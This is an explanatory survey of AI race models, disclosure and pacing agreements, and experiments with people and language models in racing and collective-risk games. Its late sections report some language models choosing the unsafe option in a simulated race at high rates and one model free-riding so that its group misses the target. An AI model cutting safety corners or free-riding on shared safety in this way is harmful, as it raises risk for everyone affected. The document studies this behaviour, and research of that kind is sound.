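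All these results come from a November 2022 draft by Stafford and colleagues, labelled preliminary. GovAI's page for the paper lists no journal version, and Fudenberg and Koh still cited it as a 2022 paper in September 2026. In their published article, Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version as showing that a larger gap raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. That summary omits the case where the laggard is too far behind to gamble, however hostile it is.

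### Sharing knowledge to keep the laggard out

A leader could also try to persuade the laggard to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, studies a pact in which the laggard gives up research on a powerful technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

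In the model, two states do research that sometimes produces useful discoveries and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Nobody knows which discovery will be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both race from then on.

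If the leader shares useful technology and the laggard stops experimenting, the laggard avoids paying for research and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. But each side is tempted to cheat. A laggard that is close behind may try to overtake the leader, and a leader that is far ahead may stop sharing because it has little to fear from a race.

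In the paper's worked example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period, which the states split equally if both have it. The leader therefore gains 0.45 in every later period by withholding one discovery. The breakthrough is ten discoveries away on average and gives the winner 1 and the loser −4 per period.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks the pact | Keeps the pact | Race |
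| 2 | Keeps the pact | Keeps the pact | No race |
| 3 or more | Keeps the pact | Breaks the pact | Race |

If the penalty for losing were only 1 per period instead of 4, the pact would not hold at any gap, because the leader would not fear a race enough to keep sharing. Higher stakes can therefore make this pact possible, whereas in Gan's model a bigger prize made labs race faster. The pact also requires ordinary discoveries to be moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race even without a pact. If they are worth too much, the two sides would not both keep the pact at any gap.

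A leader that pays the laggard to leave the race but shares no knowledge keeps moving further ahead. Eventually the laggard can no longer threaten to return, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal from the start. Sharing knowledge lets the laggard keep making that threat, so it works in some cases where payments do not, although in others only payments work.

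Stafford and Trager also test the pact when one side cannot see what the other is doing. If the laggard can do research in secret, the pact still holds for some parameter values, for example when accidents are damaging or the breakthrough is far off. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share one at fixed intervals instead. The gap then changes randomly, and the deal may collapse if the leader has nothing new to share when a transfer is due.

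Their historical case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected that they would be giving something up for nothing, and several were thought capable of building one. The final version, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in June 1968, promised these countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them.

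The treaty shows that states will accept such a bargain, but it is weaker evidence that sharing technology prevents a race. Some countries had security guarantees from a nuclear power, which gave them another reason not to build weapons. Stafford and Trager cite research suggesting that civilian nuclear assistance made recipients more likely to seek weapons, though one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The nuclear powers already had the bomb, so the treaty never had to restrain two states racing to build the first one.

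The pact also does not make the leader more careful. Every period of research in the model carries the same chance of an accident, and neither state can choose to lower it. Stafford and Trager expect that a leader without a rival would feel less pressure to neglect safety, but they do not model this effect.

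## Whether rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities

The pact that Stafford and Trager propose is easiest to keep when each side can see what the other is doing. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, however, knowing capabilities makes a race more dangerous, and teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm caused by learning something true. They would encourage teams to share what they know when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it secret otherwise. In a footnote they add that secrecy can interfere with the trust an agreement needs.

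Knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Competitors usually find it easier to hold back when they can see how each other is behaving, for example whether both are keeping to an agreed pace, because each can respond if the other breaks the agreement.

### A race that luck can decide

As described earlier, Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

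1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, a coin toss decides the race, and the original model is the case in which m is unlimited. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search widely for an approach that works, and high when the new technology is a refinement of an existing one.

Decisiveness sets how much a state gains by cutting corners. Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and both have chosen safety level s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. By the same reasoning as in the original model, this is worth (mε/4) × es, where e is enmity, and costs ε/2. Setting the two equal gives

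s = 2/(me),

or complete safety if this is above 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the two states take complete precautions when m is 2, but they choose a safety level of only 0.44 when m is 5 and 0.11 when m is 20.

The risk here depends on how decisive the states believe the race to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can raise the risk by itself.

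### What changes when capabilities become public

A state that knows only its own capability has to prepare for an average rival. Learning its rival's actual capability can raise or lower its safety. The table gives the probability of disaster for three pairs of states, calculated from the payoffs in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues with m = 6, an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44.

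| Capabilities of the two states | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong (1.32) | 9% | 63% |
| One strong, one weak (1.32 and 0.12) | 11% | 4% |
| Both weak (0.12) | 71% | 63% |

A strong state that does not know its rival's capabilities assumes it is probably ahead, so it takes considerable care. Disclosure is dangerous when two strong states learn from it that they are evenly matched, because both then cut safety sharply in a race to the bottom.

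If one state is far ahead, disclosure makes the race safer. The leader takes full precautions once it knows its lead is secure. The weak state remains careless, but it wins only about 5% of the time. Disclosure also makes a race between two weak states slightly safer, because each had feared its rival was stronger.

Whether disclosure helps overall depends on how often each kind of pair occurs and how strongly the states react. For the same enmity and range of capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Their explanation is that states that know they are evenly matched become much more careful as decisiveness falls, whereas states that know only their own capability adjust slowly. They conclude that public knowledge is best in the early stages of research or in a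 new field, and private knowledge is best near the end of a race.

The switch at m = 6 depends on a formula that appears to be wrong. If the range of capability is close to zero, all states are equally capable, so a state learns nothing from knowing its own capability and should choose the same safety level as a state with no information. With an enmity of 1 and m = 5, that level is 0.40, but the paper's formula for private information gives 0.28. The formula is right when decisiveness is unlimited, but at lower values it predicts more reckless behavior than the payoffs imply. Solving the private case directly from those payoffs changes the comparison.

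| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private (paper's formula) | Private (solved directly) | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 28% | 13% | 18% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 35% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

In this example, private information is safer than public information at both lower values of m, and the two are almost equally safe when decisiveness is unlimited. Public information can be safer in other races, as it was in the original model when enmity was low and capability mattered little. Disclosure therefore has two opposing effects, but the claim that it becomes the better policy as a race becomes less decisive has not been proved.

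The case with no information is the safest at every value of m in the table. This result has little practical use, since Emery-Xu and colleagues regard that case as a lower bound on what real states know. A government usually has some idea of whether its own programme is working.

### Historical evidence

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of disclosure with historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States discovered that it had underestimated a close rival and hurried its own delayed satellite programme. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear programme and built six bombs by 1990 without provoking a race. Most states that could build nuclear weapons know they are far behind the nuclear powers and stay out of the competition.

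The fourth case is the missile race of the 1950s, in which secrecy hid a large gap. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the Americans would give up if they thought they were far behind. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded by building its own missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 intercontinental missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible disclosure by the Soviet Union might have prevented the race.

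The dates do not support this argument well. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had learned the truth. All four cases also mainly show how fast states built things, whereas the model predicts how careful they are. South Africa had no close competitor, so it is a poor test of what happens when evenly matched rivals keep secrets.

The atomic bomb is a better example of how a mistaken belief about a rival can cause haste. Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Fear of German progress drew him into the race, though his remark does not show that this fear made the project less safe.

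### When the loser's precautions also count

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider technologies that are dangerous to test, so the loser's carelessness matters too. The chance of avoiding disaster then depends on both states' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's, where γ is between one half and 1. The risk rises as the loser's weight grows, whatever the states know about each other.

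One reason is free-riding, since each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. In the no-information case, this multiplies the safety level by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

The second term is the benefit of a state's precautions when its rival wins. A hostile state values this benefit less. If both states' precautions count equally, safety falls by a quarter when enmity is 0.5 and by half when enmity is 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with air pollution. Countries cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions after 1985 because they kept more of the benefit of cutting sulphur.

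The other reason is selection. The change affects which states are careless and how much their carelessness matters. The loser is usually the less capable state, and less capable states usually take fewer precautions, so counting the loser's choices lowers the overall level of care. When each state knows only its own capability and enmity is below 1, weak states become more careful because their choices now matter even if they lose. The most reckless states are then moderately strong ones, which are more likely to win than weak ones.

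In simulations with public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern at both moderate and high decisiveness. They also find that high decisiveness and a large share for the loser reinforce each other, so a race can become very dangerous even when enmity is still fairly low.

### Seeing whether a rival keeps the pace

The states in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues cannot respond to what a rival does, but the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can. In the main version of the paper's model, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then drop this assumption, because AI firms develop models internally before releasing them. Each new AI model stays hidden from the rival for a fixed lag, L, until the firm releases it. It earns profits and adds to the danger only once it is released.

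A longer lag before a firm detects its rival's cheating makes cheating more tempting. Suppose both firms have agreed to pace, which means moving at a fraction g of their maximum speed. A firm that secretly races throughout a lag of length L builds a lead of L(1 − g). Once the rival notices, it races too, but both firms then move at the same speed, so the rival never catches up. If the lag is one year and g is one half, the cheating firm keeps a lead worth six months of full-speed work and earns higher profits from it until a disaster happens.

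Whether firms can resist this temptation depends on the hazard. The two cutoffs are the same as before, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α and β measure how a firm's own progress and its rival's affect its profit.

- Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag, because they prefer a race to mutual restraint.
- Between the cutoffs, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than a certain maximum. This part of the result also requires that the hazard never rise above the upper cutoff.
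- Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing at any lag. The danger is so great that a firm does best to pace even if its rival would never react to cheating.

At every lag, racing by both firms is also an equilibrium. Visibility therefore makes pacing possible without guaranteeing that firms choose it.

The maximum lag is easy to calculate if the hazard is a constant λ whenever a released model is ahead of safety knowledge. Per unit of profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), where r is the discount rate. Cheating is worth

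(1 − exp(−aL))/a + exp(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + gβ + λ applies while the rival still paces and b = r − α + β + λ applies after it starts to race. If L is 0, cheating is worth 1/b, the same as an open race. Its value rises with L, and the maximum lag is the point where it equals the value of pacing.

In the earlier worked case, with a hazard of 3% a year and a discount rate of 10%, the maximum lag is about 18 years, so firms could hide their models for a long time without endangering an agreement. However, in that case a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by only about 7%, which seems far too little for AI companies. If a year of full-speed work instead multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7, and a year of its rival's work divides it by 2.6, the maximum lag is much shorter.

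| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is possible |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None |
| 3% | 7 weeks |
| 5% | 7 months |
| 10% | 19 months |
| 20% | 3.3 years |
| Above 50% | Any |

The firms in this second example gain almost nothing when both advance together, but each gains a great deal by getting ahead, so a few months of secrecy can decide whether an agreement holds. Firms can tolerate a longer lag when the technology is more dangerous.

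### When faster news backfires

Quicker news of a rival's behaviour does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm cannot restart development once it stops, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. A firm that stops alone remains in danger until its rival notices, while the rival gets further ahead. If the average delay is too long (more than 15 units of time in their example), racing until a disaster happens is an equilibrium, although it would not be one if the firms could see each other immediately.

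In the next version of the model, each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop under any circumstances. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational.

| Average delay before a firm sees that its rival has stopped | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units of time | Either stop together at once or race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 units | Only race forever |
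| Less than 0.56 units | Stop first and expect a rational rival to follow |

When news that a rival has stopped travels slowly, a firm loses a lot by waiting for proof, so firms will stop at an agreed moment if they expect each other to. With faster news, a firm loses less by waiting. Each firm would then rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. When news is very fast, a firm can safely stop first, because a rational rival will follow almost immediately.

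Very little trust is enough in this example because the hazard is extreme. If a unit of time is a year, racing firms have a 63% chance of disaster each year. The danger from faster news also arises because stopping is permanent. Firms that can slow down and speed up again, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, have less to lose by holding back before they have proof.

### Transparency about unreleased models

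The two lines of work seem to have opposite implications, but each leaves out the effect the other describes. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states cannot punish a rival for cutting corners, so learning that the rival is close only makes cutting corners more tempting. In the deployment-lag model, the firms know they start level, so new information can only show whether one of them has cheated. They can hold back because each would see the other's sprint and respond to it. Learning that a rival is close is therefore most dangerous when neither side can see or respond to what the other does next.

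Visible behaviour deters cheating only if competitors would respond to cheating by racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find something similar when states differ in how much they fear a disaster. The less fearful state takes fewer precautions, and its more fearful rival then lowers its own safety too. Transparency may therefore spread carelessness when one competitor is already careless.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that AI companies reveal internal progress before release, for instance through evaluators placed inside the firm by an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models. The strategy that sustains pacing in their model requires each firm to know only whether its rival has gone too fast. An evaluator could report that without publishing the unreleased model's capabilities. This would shorten the lag without giving rivals the detailed comparison that sets off a sprint.

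In practice, it may be hard for rivals to prove they are complying with an agreement without also revealing their capabilities. Katzke and Futerman discuss the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms treaties are rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal military secrets. The problem is worse when a technology is closely integrated with a state's other activities. An evaluator who checks how fast an AI company is advancing may have to measure how capable its models are, and the company would have to trust the evaluator with the result. Refusing inspection is also informative. The United States restricted nuclear fuel exports to South Africa because the country would not accept international inspectors, though this did not stop its nuclear programme.

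An audit shortens the lag between a company building a model and its competitors learning what the model can do, but only if those competitors learn the audit's outcome, which the White House accord does not ensure. Delaying a release for extra safety tests can make that release safer but lengthen the lag. Unless outsiders can see the internal model in the meantime, the delay can make it harder for companies to trust that their rivals are not racing ahead.

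The deployment-lag result also assumes that unreleased models are harmless. Firms that pace in the model keep their internal systems just far enough ahead of safety knowledge for it to catch up on the day of release. With a lag of one year and g equal to one half, those systems are six months of full-speed work beyond what anyone knows how to make safe. If they could cause a disaster before release, even firms that kept the agreement would be taking a shared risk. A secret sprint would be less tempting, since the cheating firm would face the extra danger earlier, but its rivals would be exposed for the whole lag without knowing it. An agreement about such systems would have to limit internal development and use as well as releases.

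## Experiments with people and language models

Theory doesn't settle whether competitors who can watch each other will slow down together or race harder. Fernández Domingos and Han studied this with pairs of people who each ran an imaginary company and saw every move the other made. They found 471 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the rest ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The players were in their late twenties on average, and 44% came from South Africa.

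### A race between two companies

In each round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved their company one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Both players also earned points in every round.

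| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A single round is a deadlock game. A player earns 1.4 points more by choosing the unsafe move over the safe one, whatever the rival does, and both players earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe.

At the end of the race, a player who won or tied after playing unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability, q, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs.

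Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. Two who are always unsafe would get 68 each without a setback, so they expect 68 × (1 − q), where q is the probability of a setback. The safe pair therefore expects more points than the unsafe pair when q is above about 13%.

| Maximum setback probability (q) | Both safe (R) | Unsafe against safe (T) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe against unsafe (S) | Game |
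|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

The race would be a prisoner's dilemma if q were between 13% and 51%, but the researchers did not test a value in that range.

A player can also cut corners just once. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a player who makes one unsafe move wins by half a step and takes on only a ninth of the maximum risk, q. Even when q is 90%, this player expects about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. Complete safety on both sides is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Small cuts in safety can also undermine it in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

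### What the players did

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when q was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had made before collecting it: that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect unsafe play.

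The experimenters added the 10% version later, after seeing that many people opened with an unsafe move. Players were more reckless in that version, but this is weak evidence that people respond to risk, because the two groups of players also differed. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. The difference in recklessness is not statistically significant in an analysis that accounts for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

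The result in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, comes from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. These analyses show a clearer response to the rival's last move than to falling behind. For a player who would otherwise play unsafe half the time, the main regression implies a rise to about 65% if the rival has just played unsafe, and to about 57% if both have just played safe and the player is a full step behind.

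The effect of falling behind is only just statistically significant, and only when the analysis includes the player's opening move. It also depends on the player's previous move. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimates are slightly reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to play unsafe again. A simpler analysis that combines all these cases shows no significant effect of position.

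The response to the rival's move holds up better, but it also shrinks when the analysis gives each pair its own baseline. An unsafe move by the rival then raises the figure only from 50% to 57%, which narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout.

The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to act unsafely that was unrelated to catching up. Losers never suffered a setback, so a player who had given up on winning could collect the extra 1.4 points per round without risk. The data cannot separate this motive from the one Stafford and colleagues describe in their theory, which is to gamble on overtaking the leader.

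### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a team that includes Fernández Domingos and Han had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with the human players. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Five of the seven are small, cheap versions rather than their makers' strongest systems.

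Over the first five rounds, people made the unsafe choice 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models. The models also differed in how they responded to the risk of a setback. The next table shows the share of unsafe choices at each level of risk (the figures for people leave out the first round).

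| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The paper's title describes the models' behaviour as "extreme policies". People's rates of unsafe play covered almost the whole range from never to always, whereas each model's rate usually stayed within a narrow band. An algorithm that grouped similar games found 11 patterns of play, all of which occurred among people. Three mostly safe patterns accounted for 95% of GPT-5-nano's games, and two patterns that open with both players safe accounted for all of Claude Opus 5's.

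The researchers also sorted the human players into four types. Cautious starters made up 39% of the players, and another 50% opened aggressively and then tended to copy their rival. By the same criteria, GPT-5-nano was a cautious starter in 99% of its games. The Gemini models were aggressive starters in 77% to 83% of their games and cautious starters in 2% or fewer.

Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on almost every decision at the lowest risk and on almost none at high risk. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it switched at a risk somewhere between 10% and 60%. Two identical players earn more with this policy than by always playing safe or always playing unsafe, because safe play starts to earn more at a risk of 13%.

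A model's policy also depends heavily on its instructions. The researchers sometimes described the company's executive on a six-level scale from cautious to bold. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, so a model's average rate of unsafe play partly reflects the prompts used. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play.

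A model can also choose a valid move without understanding how it affects the race. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The paper reports this test only for that model, so it does not show how well the other seven understood the game.

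GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also played races of three to five companies.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

The theoretical models mostly predict that more rivals mean less safety, but these figures show no steady trend. They are a weak test because there were ten races for each combination of language model, risk and number of companies, and adding a company also changed the round payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

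GPT-5-nano chose unsafely in 33% of its decisions when it was last and 20% when it led. When its prompt described a bold executive, the pattern reversed, with 50% unsafe decisions when it was last and 63% when it led. The researchers suspect that this happened because a company that plays unsafe advances faster and so tends to be in front.

In both studies, a setback harmed only the player that caused it, so the studies test how people and models behave under competition, but not how they respond to a disaster that would harm everyone.

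### Groups that face a shared disaster

Another kind of experiment tests the shared danger without the race. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game to imitate climate negotiations. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a known probability that they all lose everything.

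An equal share of the target is 20 units, half of a player's money. If everyone pays an equal share, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability of disaster. Paying is therefore better for the group when p is above 50%. Nobody gains by paying alone, so paying nothing is an equilibrium even when p is 90% and each player expects to keep only 4. When p is above 50%, reaching the target is also an equilibrium, so the game resembles a stag hunt.

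*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Milinski's groups reached the target in half of their games when p was 90% and in none when it was 10%. People responded to a large shared danger, as the optimistic models predict, but half of the groups still failed when they would probably lose everything by failing.

*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) describes a later version with p at 90%. Two thirds of the groups succeeded when people played for themselves, and 87% succeeded when people handed the decisions to artificial agents. The researchers attribute the difference to people choosing agents that would help the group. An agent chosen in advance may also be less likely to stop contributing when another player stops. Most participants still said they would rather play for themselves.

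### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in Milinski's game know exactly how much the group must contribute to prevent the disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, found that fear of crossing a known threshold makes cooperation almost certain, and that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes little difference. But uncertainty about where the threshold lies causes cooperation to collapse.

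In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty about a tipping point groups of ten could face and still cooperate. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Players first proposed a target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each version of the game.

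The results fit this calculation. A group that needs 150 chips must buy at least 50 expensive ones, which costs the group €50 and saves it €150. When everybody knows the threshold is 150, the chip that reaches it is worth just over €15 to its buyer. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. The table gives the value of one more expensive chip to its buyer, including the €0.05, when the group's total is within the uncertain range.

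| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is decisive | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Cooperation disappeared in the versions where a chip was worth less than it cost. The disaster was equally bad in every version, and only the effect of one person's contribution changed. Optimistic and pessimistic models of races also differ in this effect. Nobody knows how much safety work would prevent an AI disaster, so AI developers are more like the players who were given a wide range of possible thresholds than those who knew the threshold.

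Other experiments have found the same main result. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group reached the threshold when it knew what the threshold was. Groups did especially badly when they did not even know how likely each possible threshold was.

Warnings about where the threshold lies may help if they are precise enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave 240 people at an Australian university $40 each to play Milinski's game. A group whose contributions fell short of the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In round six, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and some that it was between $108 and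 $132. The narrower warning increased contributions and made disaster less likely, though not reliably, and the wider one did not help.

Hurlstone and colleagues also report that when players know the threshold, their proposals for the group, personal pledges and actual payments are similar. When players don't know it, they pledge less than they propose and pay less than they pledge. Pledges helped in one experiment with a known threshold, where the software made three players pay the maximum and three pay nothing for the first three rounds. Groups that could not communicate kept paying unequally, while groups whose members could announce their intentions avoided disaster much more often.

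### Language models and shared disaster

Huynh and colleagues ran Milinski's game with five language models at eleven levels of risk, from 0% to 100%. In each game, all the players were copies of the same model. They also repeated the game without risk after telling each model that only its own payoff mattered.

| Model | Average payment out of 40, no risk | The same, when told that only its own payoff matters | Games that reached the target, all risk levels |
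|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

Unlike people, most of the models paid about the same whatever the risk, and four of the five paid even when there was no disaster to prevent. Several could identify which choice had the higher payoff at a given risk, but they did not change what they paid. With the instruction about its own payoff, GPT-5.6 Luna paid 7.7 when the risk was 10% and 20.1 when it was 90%, and no other model adjusted this much.

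The high success rates were also fragile. Qwen3-235B usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups missed the target by one round of payments. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players never failed, because each paid exactly its share, but only 11 of 30 groups succeeded when Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six. Groups that had paid more than necessary could make up for the missing payment.

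Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if players copied those who earned more, as in Han's evolutionary models. Within any one group, the player who contributes least earns most, even if that makes the group fail. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation therefore favoured Qwen3-235B. At a 90% risk, the groups this process produced reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30, where players were mixed into many different groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite prevailed when the risk was 50% or more. A few leading AI companies that mainly watch one another are more like the single group, so imitation among them could favour the least careful.

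### What small games can show about firms and states

Games like these are best at testing whether something in a model changes people's behaviour at all. Milinski could not have predicted from the payoffs alone how often a group would reach the safer of two equilibria. The evidence that cooperation collapses under a wide threshold is strong because several experiments found it. Comparisons between versions of a game are more trustworthy than the rates in any one version. In the race experiment, 56% of choices were unsafe, but this does not show how often a real company would skip a safety test.

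The stakes in these experiments differ from real ones in kind as well as size. Participants who suffer a disaster lose only money that the experimenter provided. In the race experiment, players who had a setback lost only their winnings, whereas the models that predict restraint depend on a further loss several times the size of the prize, which no laboratory can ethically create. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a government that feared for its country's survival would stop racing.

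The players were also individuals who decided alone and anonymously, and in the race experiment they made their decisions within about 20 minutes. Firms and states have advisers, boards and voters, and they can sign contracts, inspect one another and remember a betrayal for decades. Some of these differences would make firms and states more careful than the participants, but loyalty to a company or country could make them more hostile. Milinski's *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* describes a version that is a little closer to real negotiations, with 18 players divided into six "countries" of three.

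Language models are poor substitutes for people in this research because their choices depend heavily on the prompt and vary little from game to game. Their behaviour is more useful for learning about the models themselves, which matters if companies or governments let them negotiate or manage shared resources on their behalf. Huynh and colleagues tested only one game, in English, and ran it ten times per condition.
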